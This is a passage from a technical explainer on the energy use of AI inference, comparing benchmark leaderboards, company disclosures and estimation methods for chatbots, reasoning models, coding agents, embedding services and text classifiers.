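This is about 26 times the 0.031 joules that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for reading a token with a model of similar size. They used long prompts in batches of sixteen, while in AI Energy Score the processor has to load the whole model for a query of only 23 tokens. At 32 bits, the model takes up about 28 gigabytes, which an H100 needs 8.5 milliseconds to load. At full power, loading alone uses 6 joules, or 0.26 joules per token. Slow 32-bit arithmetic and software overhead probably explain most of the rest. The task also compares two sentences, which may require running the model twice.

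Mistral-7B used only 0.19 joules per input token, including the energy to write its output. So the embedding model looks almost four times more efficient per query but more than four times less efficient per token. A fairer comparison would give both models the same text at the same precision. At 0.031 joules per token, embedding a 369-token text would take about 11 joules, roughly a sixth of what the two generators used. This is a rough estimate, and it depends on the generators' short outputs.

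### Only ten tokens of output

The generators in this test wrote very little. A configuration file on Hugging Face, which hosts the project, sets both the minimum and maximum output to ten new tokens. The file comes from a run on an A100, not an official H100 test, but the leaderboard's figures fit the same limit. By Verma's measurements, Llama 3.1 8B uses about 4 joules per output token at batch size 1, or about 40 joules for ten tokens. Reading a 369-token prompt adds about 11 joules, for a total of about 51, which is reasonably close to the leaderboard's 63.

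The text generation scores are therefore a poor guide to how much energy a normal chatbot answer uses. At the same 4 joules per token, a 500-token answer would take about 2,000 joules at batch size 1, more than 30 times the leaderboard figure. The scores are more useful for tasks where the model replies with a label or a few words.

Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025) shows the effect of longer outputs. The test used 100 prompts on a server with eight A100s:

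| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.49 Wh | 0.98 Wh | 2.02 Wh |
| Phi-4 | 4.03 Wh | 6.79 Wh | 7.93 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.91 Wh | 7.38 Wh | 9.68 Wh |

The energy used by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose in proportion to the length of its output. The other two models used only about twice as much energy when the output was four times as long, so a large part of their energy use did not depend on length.

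These figures are very high. With 100 output tokens, Phi-4 used 285 joules per token. Its AI Energy Score result is 28.74 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 10 joules per token if it wrote ten tokens per query. The first figure is about 28 times the second, probably because CodeCarbon counted the whole server, including GPUs that were doing little or nothing, but the article gives no breakdown. You would learn almost nothing about two models by comparing one's figure from the first test with the other's from the second.

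### A cleaner comparison, and the problem with stars

The text classification task in AI Energy Score avoids most of these problems. Every model receives the same texts, which average 157 tokens, and runs at 32-bit precision. The models based on BERT classify a text in one forward pass, much as an embedding model would, while the T5 models generate the label as text. DistilBERT and T5-small each have a little over 60 million parameters, but DistilBERT used 0.22 Wh per 1,000 texts and T5-small used 2.22, so generating the label took ten times as much energy. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, used 27.79 Wh. The scores don't measure accuracy.

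The leaderboard also gives each model one to five stars, which are easy to misread. AI Energy Score divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use for a task into five equal bands. A few large models make that range so wide that 15 of the 19 embedding models get five stars, even though energy use among those 15 varies by a factor of about nine. Because each task has its own range, stars can't be compared across tasks. The embedding model SFR-Embedding-Mistral gets one star at 5.22 Wh, while the text generator OLMo-1B gets five at 5.59 Wh.

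The project planned to update the leaderboard every six months, but its newest tests are from December 2025. The embedding results are all from February 2025, so the leaderboard lacks newer embedding models such as Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma.

### Reasoning switched off and on

The December 2025 tests included reasoning models. AI Energy Score lists five smaller models with reasoning switched off and on, in Wh per 1,000 queries:

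| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,478.96 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 | 514 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.39 | 11,811.18 | 343 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 | 697 |

With reasoning on, one query to Phi-4-reasoning-plus took 9.5 Wh, enough to run a 40-watt light bulb for 14 minutes. SmolLM3-3B used more, although it has about a fifth as many parameters. The length of the reasoning evidently matters more here than the size of the model. The Gemma result is odd, since that version is a base model not trained to answer questions. It may have kept writing until it reached a limit.

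The ratios probably overstate what reasoning adds to a normal answer. With reasoning off, Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 66 joules per query. Judging by Verma's figures for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that is enough for about ten tokens, so the ten-token limit seems to have applied here too. At the same energy per token, the 34,000 joules used with reasoning on would correspond to roughly 5,000 tokens, and the ratio of 514 would compare thousands of tokens of reasoning with an answer cut off after about ten. Compared with a complete answer of 500 tokens, the ratio would be closer to ten.

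News reports gave much lower averages than this table. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times more power on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off. Fortune (2025) ran the same story a day later with a figure of 30, which suggests a correction. Both articles wrote "power", but the study measured energy. Such an average depends heavily on which models it includes and what it compares them with.

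### ML.ENERGY: measurements on busy servers

ML.ENERGY, a project based at the University of Michigan, measures generative models under conditions closer to those of a commercial service. It uses vLLM, the serving software that gave Verma the best results, and lets the server process many requests at once. Requests then start and finish at different times, so nobody can read the energy of a single one from the processor's counter. Chung and colleagues get around this by waiting until the batch is full and measuring only while it stays full:

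Energy per response = (energy while full / tokens generated while full) × average tokens per response

The method leaves out the start and end of the test, when the batch is smaller and each token takes more energy, so its results represent a well-used server. A service with long quiet periods would use more energy per response.

In February 2026, ML.ENERGY announced version 3.0 of its leaderboard, with new models, reasoning tasks and Nvidia's newer B200 processor (*Release*, 2026). The accompanying study, *Where Do the Joules Go* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 46 models and seven tasks in 1,858 configurations. None of the tasks uses embedding models.

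Reasoning about hard science questions used 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation. The averages across models were 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh) and 184 joules (0.05 Wh). Responses to the science questions were about ten times as long, at 6,988 tokens against 717, and each token took more energy. Results for Qwen 3 32B, a model that can work with or without reasoning, show both effects:

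| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation, reasoning off | Science questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J |

Long chains of reasoning fill the key-value cache, so fewer requests fit in memory at once. This doubles the energy per token, and the output is 11 times as long, so each response takes 23 times as much energy. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the science questions were also harder than the conversation prompts. But it compares complete responses, so it is a better guide to normal use than the ratios from AI Energy Score.

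The two benchmarks also give very different absolute figures. In ML.ENERGY, Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for a conversational answer of 627 tokens. In AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 8B, which has a quarter of the parameters, used 63 joules for what were probably ten tokens. ML.ENERGY used a newer processor, the B200, but most of the difference comes from handling hundreds of requests together. Chung and colleagues criticise AI Energy Score for using a batch size of 1, which they argue leaves the processor underused and inflates the results. The criticism is fair for a commercial chatbot, but the ML.ENERGY figures are far too low for one person with a private server.

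In the ML.ENERGY tests, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Verma measured a 47-fold reduction, but that was relative to single requests. Between batches of 16 and 64, Verma's figures also fell by a factor of about three.

Batch size can change which version of a model uses less energy. Developers often store parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory and computation. Chung and colleagues found that in batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because of the extra conversion steps. In batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%. Small batches may not have this effect with every kind of compression, since Verma's compressed version of Qwen3-32B used about a third less energy than the original even for single requests.

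Adding hardware can also save energy. GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models, fits on one H100 but leaves room for only 64 requests at a time. With two H100s, the batch can grow to 2,048 requests, and the lowest achievable energy per token falls by 68%. When the batch size stays the same, a second GPU usually raises the energy per token, because the two GPUs have to exchange data and each does less work.

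The choice of model matters at least as much as these settings. Michigan Engineering (2026), the university's news service, reports that for some tasks the energy use of openly available models differs by a factor of 300. If a generator uses far more energy than an embedding model, there may be a much more efficient generator, and a fair test should include one.

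## Estimating the energy of a commercial AI service

Customers of a commercial AI service cannot measure the energy its servers use, and companies rarely reveal how large their models are or how many requests they process together. Customers can often find out how quickly an answer arrived and, because developers pay by the token, how many tokens they used. An analyst can then estimate the energy use by relying on the company's own disclosure, calculating from an assumed model size, starting from the speed of a similar server, or matching the hidden model to open models whose energy use someone has measured.

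### Company disclosures

The most detailed published figure is Google's estimate of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, or 0.10 Wh by the narrower method. To get the 0.24 Wh figure, Elsworth and colleagues measured power at the servers' power supplies for at least a day and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The total includes the models that sort and route prompts as well as the one that writes the answer. It excludes training, external networks and users' own devices. Google did not publish token counts, so nobody can convert the figure to a longer prompt. The energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the previous year, mostly because of changes to the models, so the figure may be a poor guide to Gemini today.

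OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain what the figure includes or whether it was measured. Elsworth and colleagues conclude that it cannot be compared with other estimates. Altman's figure is also an average, while Google's is a median.

Customers have had little data beyond these two figures since. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, found that no major provider published energy per token as of October 2026. The French company Mistral has published the carbon and water footprint of a 400-token answer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers emissions reports, but none of these reports breaks down AI use by model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy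 consumption, but only for regulators.

### Calculating from an assumed model size

*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, applies the 2N rule to GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's main model. It assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and that a typical answer has 500 tokens.

- **Operations:** 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion.
- **Time:** an H100 at its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second would need 0.1 seconds. Epoch AI assumed that real servers reach 10% of that speed, which makes it one second.
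- **Energy:** each processor accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the server and the data centre. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

The 10% figure is the least certain input. Epoch AI supported it with the prices that hosting companies charge for the open model Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged $3.50 per million output tokens. Renting the processors would cost only about 22 cents per million tokens if they ran at full speed. If the hosts make no profit, they reach about 6% of the H100's 8-bit speed, which equals 13% of the 16-bit speed in the calculation above. If they do make a profit, the processors run faster than this and use less energy per token. Epoch AI notes that other assumptions about size, speed and length could lower the result to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh.

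The older figure of 3 Wh, which many articles still repeat, comes from a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries. The estimate assumed a model with 175 billion parameters running on an older processor, the A100, at full power. Most importantly, it assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output, or about 1,500 words, which is more text than people usually ask a chatbot for at once.

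Epoch AI's method is least reliable for long inputs. It gives about 2.4 Wh for a 10,000-token document with a 500-token answer, and around 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, because it assumes that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Companies that accept very long inputs have almost certainly found more efficient methods, but outsiders don't know which ones each company uses.

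### Starting from a server's speed

An analyst can avoid guessing how hard the processors work by using the measured speed of a busy server. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took this approach. All of them work at Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* has since published the study. In simplified form, their formula is

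Energy per query = server power × output tokens / tokens per second × PUE.

For example, a server with eight H100s has a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts and draws about 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts. In one benchmark, such a server running Llama 3.1 405B generated 2,050 tokens per second across all the requests it was handling, which works out to 3.5 joules per token. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer takes about 1,250 joules, or 0.35 Wh.

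Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with varying answer lengths, power draws and PUEs. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning queries, which had a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median energy was 3.91 Wh.

The result depends heavily on how fast the server generates tokens. In a second benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B from the same study, with the same hardware and text lengths, the server generated 3,662 tokens per second. That would cut the 0.35 Wh in the example to 0.19 Wh. Both benchmarks used fully loaded servers. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) notes that many real installations have uneven demand and long idle periods, which raise the energy per token.

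Oviedo and colleagues also had no speed measurements for answers longer than about 4,000 tokens. They assumed the speed stays constant beyond that length, but it falls as the key-value cache grows, so 3.91 Wh is probably too low for the models they studied. Their main results assume 500 input tokens, which suits a chat but not a tool that reads whole documents.

### Matching closed models to open ones

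The fourth method is to find open models that behave like the closed one. In an early version of this method, *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) combined the speed of 30 models with a statistical guess at the hardware behind each. It estimated that GPT-4o used 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer and that the most energy-intensive models used more than 29 Wh for a long prompt.

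Jegham and other researchers developed the idea further in CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, which the Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026. Sasha Luccioni, who leads AI Energy Score, founded the group with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce, as Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reported. CLEER works in three steps:

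1. Measure the speed and energy of open models on known hardware. The group ran more than 2,400 tests with over 425 million tokens.
2. Find the five measured models that most resemble the closed model, and use its published speed and response time to infer the batch size.
3. Read the energy at that batch size from the open models' power curves.

The method works only if similar speed means similar hardware and software. A company can make a model respond faster by running smaller batches, which uses more energy, or by using a more efficient chip, which may use less. Outsiders can't always tell which it has done. The problem is worse for services that run on Google's own chips, because outsiders mostly test open models on Nvidia processors.

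Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* shows results for standard chat and agent sessions. It uses the same number of tokens for every model, so the comparison doesn't penalise a model that tends to give long answers. The default PUE is 1.45, and changing it to Google's 1.09 would lower the electricity figure by a quarter. According to Llopis-Garcia, the group puts the combined upward uncertainty at 62% and has not published each model's energy per token.

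EcoLogits, a free library that developers add to their programs, estimates the parameter count of each closed model and applies energy figures from open models. In 2025, Elsworth and colleagues got 1.83 to 6.95 Wh from its calculator for a 50-token answer, at least seven times Google's figure for a median prompt. Since November 2025, EcoLogits has taken its energy per token from the ML.ENERGY leaderboard, which measures busy servers, so those older results no longer apply. It still counts only output tokens, so its estimates are too low for requests with long inputs.

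### Why so many estimates are near 0.3 Wh

| Source | Wh per query | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Median Gemini text prompt, measured by Google |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | GPT-4o, 500 output tokens, calculated |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | Median for large open models, simulated |
| Sam Altman | 0.34 | Average ChatGPT query, method unknown |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 | GPT-4o, 300 output tokens, inferred from speed |

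These estimates are only partly independent. Epoch AI and Oviedo and colleagues both assume H100s running at about 70% of maximum power, and both take that percentage from the same research group. They also assume similar answer lengths. Google's measurement doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, so it is good evidence that a short answer from a busy server takes a few tenths of a watt-hour. But Google measured a different model on different chips, so its result can't confirm the figure for ChatGPT.

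A newer estimate from Epoch AI is higher, at about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

### What a median hides

Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then counts prompts up the ranking until it reaches half of the total. The median is the average energy per prompt for the model at that point. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an overall average.

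The median makes sense for describing a typical prompt, but it doesn't show how much energy the heavy ones use. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a model that uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and 40% go to one that uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh and the average is 2.1 Wh. If the heavier model's consumption doubled, the median wouldn't change.

Using more realistic numbers, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh per query, which is more than twice their median of 0.31 Wh. Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 for idle capacity, spare servers and networking, which the median leaves out. The rest comes from queries with long answers, which raise the average.

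If one query in ten involves long reasoning, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and those queries account for about 60% of it. The median query is still an ordinary one, so estimating the total consumption of a service, or of an office full of programmers, requires the mean energy per query rather than the median.

### Agents

The gap is widest for agents. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of personal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. Only 0.4% of these tokens were output. About 96% were cached tokens, meaning text that the model had already processed and had to draw on again at each step.

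Hausfather's best estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt. Multiplying the number of prompts by Google's median energy per prompt would have given 0.3 kWh.

The token counts come from logs on Hausfather's own computer, so the uncertainty lies in the energy per token. The main estimate uses rates from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed. Llopis-Garcia gives these rates as 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, before a PUE of 1.10. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% as much energy as a new input token. Applied to the published token shares, this gives roughly:

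| Tokens | Number | Wh per 1,000 tokens, with PUE | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | 3.07 billion | 0.035 | 108 kWh |
| New input | 115 million | 0.35 | 41 kWh |
| Output | 13 million | 1.06 | 14 kWh |

Two thirds of the estimated energy depends on the assumption that a cached token uses 10% as much energy as a new one, a figure Hausfather took from Anthropic's prices. The total would be about 65 kWh at 1% and about 325 kWh at 25%, a spread that covers nearly all of the published range of 70 to 330 kWh. Llopis-Garcia's method sets the figure at a sixth, which would raise the total to about 235 kWh.

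The software developer Simon Couch, whom Hausfather cites, estimated that a median Claude Code session uses 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's session. The estimates differ mainly because Hausfather's agent did more work. His session involved around ten million tokens and Couch's involved 592,000, so both estimates come to 60 or 70 Wh per million tokens.

Watershed's own estimate for an agent's task is 50 to 500 Wh for 5 to 50 calls to the model, or about 10 Wh per call. This is close to Hausfather's 12 Wh, but the match may be luck, because Watershed multiplied a chatbot figure by the reasoning ratio from AI Energy Score. That ratio seems to compare full reasoning with answers cut off after ten tokens.

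The statistician and software developer Hadley Wickham made a separate estimate in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (November 2026). Wickham started with Kimi K3, an open model, on a server with eight Nvidia GB300 processors. The server handles about 48,000 tokens per second at full load and draws 15.9 kilowatts, including a PUE of 1.25. Wickham estimated 0.14 kWh per million tokens at 75% load. To include closed models, Wickham assumed that energy is proportional to price, which gave 0.20 kWh per dollar. At that rate, spending of $5,871 over 6.3 months came to about 1,200 kWh.

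Wickham's calculation makes a mistake in going from full to 75% load. Because processors draw power even when idle, each token takes about 10% more energy at the lower load. Wickham added the 10% to the power of the whole server, raising it to 17.5 kilowatts, and then also divided by the smaller number of tokens. But a server doesn't draw more power at a lower load. Adding 10% to the energy per token at full load instead gives about 0.10 kWh per million tokens.

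Wickham's usage adds up to about 6.0 billion tokens, 98% of them cached. The total depends a great deal on the method:

| Method, applied to the same 6.0 billion tokens | Energy |
|---|---|
| Hausfather's average energy per token | 320 kWh |
| Wickham's corrected rate, the same for every model | 610 kWh |
| Wickham's corrected rate, scaled by price | 860 kWh |
| Wickham's published figure | 1,200 kWh |

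Hausfather's result is probably the better starting point because it separates cached tokens from the others, but the true figure could plausibly be two or three times higher or lower. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than a thousand times the energy needed for a thousand median chatbot prompts.

Anyone repeating the exercise should check how the log records tokens, because Claude Code can write several lines for one response and repeat the full token count on each. Hausfather found that adding up all the lines overstates usage by a factor of 2.2.

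### Hosted embedding services

Many companies also sell embeddings, where the customer sends text and gets vectors back. The disclosures from Google, OpenAI and Mistral concern chatbots and don't cover embeddings. Llopis-Garcia also leaves them out, because they lack measurements under the benchmark protocol that the method is based on. A formula that counts only output tokens, like the one in EcoLogits, would estimate the energy of an embedding request as zero.

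Open models can provide a rough range. The small and large Qwen embedding models from the earlier examples serve as the two ends here, for a text of about 500 tokens:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 billion parameters, large batches | 8 billion parameters |
| GPU energy | 0.7 J | 14 J |
| Factor for the whole data centre | 1.7 (Google) | 2.6 (European average PUE) |
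| Total per text | 1.2 J (0.0003 Wh) | 36 J (0.01 Wh) |
| Total per million tokens | 0.7 Wh | 20 Wh |

The high estimate is about one twenty-fourth of the energy used by Google's median prompt. At Watershed's rate, a large generative model would use about 350 Wh to process a million input tokens.

The actual energy use could fall outside this range. The service may use a model with more than 8 billion parameters, which would raise the high estimate roughly in proportion. Short search queries processed one at a time also take far more energy per token than long documents processed in batches, so it is better to estimate their energy per query.

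Epoch AI's 10% assumption is unsuitable here because it describes servers that spend most of their time in decode. It would give 85 joules of electricity for the larger model, more than twice the high estimate. In Mazurek's test, the same model reached about 42% of the H100's rated speed.

### Why price is a poor substitute

The bill is a poor basis for estimating energy, because electricity appears to be only about 4% of the price. At 20 cents per kWh, the published 0.14 kWh costs about 3 cents, while the million tokens cost Wickham 69 cents. Most of the rest pays for hardware, staff, research and profit. Wickham justifies the method by saying that electricity is the main cost of serving one more token, but these figures seem inconsistent with that. Wickham also doubts that companies price their models rationally.

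A price difference can easily come from one of these other costs. Anthropic's Fable 5 accounted for 43% of Wickham's spending but only 24% of the tokens. Scaling by price assigns it 43% of the energy, although nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it uses more energy per token than the company's cheaper models. Epoch AI adds that a company can lower its price by generating tokens more slowly.

General spending factors are worse, since they apply one average to a whole industry. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 on a leading model. Its estimated emissions are 13.4 tonnes when calculated from spending, but 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes when calculated from token counts. For the purchases that Llopis-Garcia examined, the spending method gave 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate. It could also underestimate emissions if a provider sold its service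 below cost. Token counts from the provider's billing page avoid this problem, even when the energy per token is only a rough estimate.

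## Comparing tools that do the same job

An embedding is useful only after other software turns it into a label or a list of search results, while a generative model can write the label itself. A fair comparison therefore adds up the energy used in every step needed to produce the user's result.

The tools may also differ in how often they get that result right. The simplest way to allow for this is to divide by accuracy:

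Energy per correct result = energy per attempt / share of correct attempts

A tool that uses 10 joules per attempt and is right half the time uses 20 joules per correct result.

### Sorting public submissions

Government agencies that consult the public can receive many objections and must forward each one to the responsible department. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) of the German Environment Agency tested which models do this best. They used 378 statements from the public about where Germany should store highly radioactive waste, each already labelled with one of 14 topics. They trained classifiers on a random half of the statements and tested every model on the other 189, then repeated this with nine more random splits.

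The classifiers used either logistic regression, a simple linear method, or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Their input was word counts, character sequences or embeddings from a model with 278 million parameters. The eleven generative models, including four reasoning models, received no training for the task. They had to choose one of the 14 topics listed in their prompt.

This table converts some of the results to joules per text:

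| Tool | Accuracy | Joules per text | Joules per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 57% | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| XGBoost on embeddings | 47% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 106 | 236 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 112 | 319 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 927 | 1,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 46% | 13,400 | 29,100 |

The linear classifier on embeddings was the most accurate of all 17 tools. The best generative model, Qwen 2.5 72B, used about 400 times as much energy per text as the classifier and 450 times as much per correct label. The DeepSeek reasoning version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was slightly less accurate.

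The tools' energy use spans more than six orders of magnitude. For all 189 texts, a linear classifier on character sequences used about 0.4 joules, while the reasoning model used 2.5 million.

The figures for the fastest tools are very uncertain, though. CodeCarbon, the measuring software, recorded power only every 15 seconds, and the embedding classifier finished in 1.6 seconds. In a later test, the classifier used 0.0021 Wh for 200 news texts, compared with 0.12 Wh for the 189 submissions. A difference in text length is unlikely to explain this 57-fold gap. Even by the higher figure, the most efficient generative model used 46 times as much energy as the classifier.

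The generative models probably used more energy in this set-up than they needed to. Llama 3.1 8B labelled only about five texts per second on an H100, which suggests it handled them one at a time. On Verma's figures, batches of 16 would cut the energy for writing the labels about fourteenfold. The generative models would still use more energy than the embedding classifier, which could use batches too. The H100 was also poorly suited to such short replies. Qwen 2.5 7B finished sooner on an older V100 processor and used less than half the energy.

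Zschache and Hartwig offer a rule for estimating energy use from running time when energy can't be measured. On their H100 system, the energy in watt-hours was about (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × running time in seconds. For Qwen 2.5 72B, which ran for 164 seconds on two GPUs, the rule gives 46 Wh, close to the measured 49 Wh. But for the embedding classifier it gives 0.31 Wh, more than twice the recorded value.

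### The advantage of labelled examples

The main objection to this comparison is that the classifiers had 189 labelled examples and the generative models had none. Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge this and say that in a real application they would give a generative model background information about the data and the categories.

The missing information probably affected the results a lot. Two of the 14 topics were "geoWK" and "Anwendung geoWK" ("application of geoWK"), and the prompt didn't define the abbreviation or distinguish the two topics. A new employee given only this list would also struggle. The test therefore partly measures knowledge of the agency's filing system, which only the classifiers had a chance to learn. The generative models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

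Giving the generative model examples would make it more accurate but would not close the energy gap. One example for each topic, at perhaps 100 tokens each, would add 1,400 tokens to the prompt. At the 0.031 joules per token that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for reading, the examples would add 43 joules per text, unless the server caches the repeated part of the prompt.

So the result is a good reason to use a classifier when labelled examples exist, as in an office that has sorted its post for years. It is less relevant to a new task with no examples. An embedding model can also handle such a task, by comparing each text with a short description of each topic, but the study did not include this method. The energy figures also leave out training the classifiers and labelling the examples.

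### What an extra correct answer costs

Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public datasets, with 200 training and 200 test texts each. This time at least one generative model beat the best classifier on every dataset. The table shows how much extra energy each additional correct answer took:

| Task | Embedding classifier | Generative model | Extra correct answers per 200 texts | Wh per extra correct answer |
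|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 83% | Llama 3.1 70B: 88% | 10 | 3.4 |
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 43% | Llama 3.1 8B: 58% | 30 | 0.16 |
| Film reviews | 79% | Llama 3.1 8B: 87% | 16 | 0.26 |
| Emotions | 59% | Phi 3.5 MoE: 60% | 2 | 4.4 |

The generative models had the clearest advantage on star ratings, where the best of them, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 68%. Judging whether a review deserves two stars or three takes more understanding than recognising that an article is about sport. The one-point difference on emotions may be chance. According to the study, the generative models may also have been trained on some of the texts, because these datasets are widely available online.

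The last column of the table is useful because mistakes take energy to correct. Suppose that someone corrects each wrong label in two minutes on a 30-watt laptop, which uses 1 Wh. Llama 3.1 8B then saves energy overall on star ratings and film reviews, because each extra correct answer takes only 0.16 or 0.26 Wh. Using the larger model for news topics takes more energy than it saves, at 3.4 Wh for each extra correct answer, and so does moving from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen 2.5 72B for star ratings, at 1.7 Wh. If a mistake leads to an unnecessary site visit, the extra energy for the model is trivial compared with the trip in all of these cases.

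Energy per correct result can mislead when the tools differ a lot in accuracy. On the German submissions, the linear classifier on character sequences used about 0.006 joules per correct label, hundreds of times less than the embedding classifier. But it got 59% of the labels wrong, and its low energy use doesn't help a department that receives the wrong letters. A better comparison includes only tools that reach a minimum accuracy set in advance, or counts the energy used to correct errors.

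The test should also check that a model's replies are usable. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1% on news topics, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. It probably gave its answers in the wrong format. Changing the prompt might have fixed this using almost no extra energy.

### Checking a claim of "100 times"

Auville, de Oliveira Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection*, trained small classifiers on embeddings of program code to find mistakes in software for supercomputers. They report that computing the embeddings takes about 100 times less energy than a query to GPT-4o. They measured 0.0073 Wh per 1,000 tokens for the embeddings, and took an estimate of 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o query from Jegham and colleagues. Dividing the two gives

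0.42 / 0.0073 = 58.

Given the margin of error on the GPT-4o estimate, ±0.13 Wh, the ratio could be from 40 to 75. The GPT-4o query covers only 400 tokens, 100 of input and 300 of output. Comparing the two per token, which would give a ratio of 144, is wrong because the embedding model generates no output. The number of output tokens in the query depends on the answer and hardly at all on the length of the program.

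The two figures also differ in scope, since the embedding figure covers the CPU and GPU of one machine, while the GPT-4o estimate includes data centre overhead. On the other hand, the embedding software was not very efficient. It used 0.026 joules per token, about as much as Mazurek calculates for a much larger model with 8 billion parameters.

A more serious problem is that the energy estimate is for GPT-4o, but Auville and colleagues tested Qwen-3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not measure the energy use of either. With a carefully written prompt, Claude correctly judged whether a program contained an invalid parameter in 93.6% of cases in a standard benchmark, compared with 79.1% for the embedding classifier. If a Claude query used as much energy as the GPT-4o estimate, each correct verdict beyond the classifier's would take about 2.8 Wh. A programmer's computer could easily use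 more than that while the programmer looks for a mistake that the classifier missed.

### Using a language model for only part of a search

A tool can also do most of the work with the lower-energy method and a small part with the higher-energy one. Porat and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries*, tried this for document search. A keyword search first produces a long list of documents. DeepSeek V3, a large generative model, scores 15 of them for relevance, and a small model learns to predict these scores, mostly from embeddings. The system then repeatedly picks the document whose predicted score differs most from its keyword ranking, has DeepSeek score it, and updates the small model.

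The experiment used 50 search topics, each described at three levels of detail. With the longest descriptions, 24% of the first ten results from the keyword search were relevant. Having DeepSeek score every document raised this to 53%. The combined system reached 46% with 100 rounds of scoring, using 3.3% of the energy needed to score every document.

That percentage is the share of documents that DeepSeek reads. The combined system used 430 kilojoules per search, or 4.3 kilojoules for each document DeepSeek scored. At that rate, the 12.9 megajoules (3.6 kWh) for scoring every document correspond to 3,000 documents. The energy per document is an estimate based on the method of Jegham and colleagues, but an error in it would hardly affect the ratio. The choice of baseline matters more, because few search systems would have a large model read 3,000 documents. The published comparison leaves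 out the option of having DeepSeek score only the top 100 keyword results, which would use about the same energy as the combined system.

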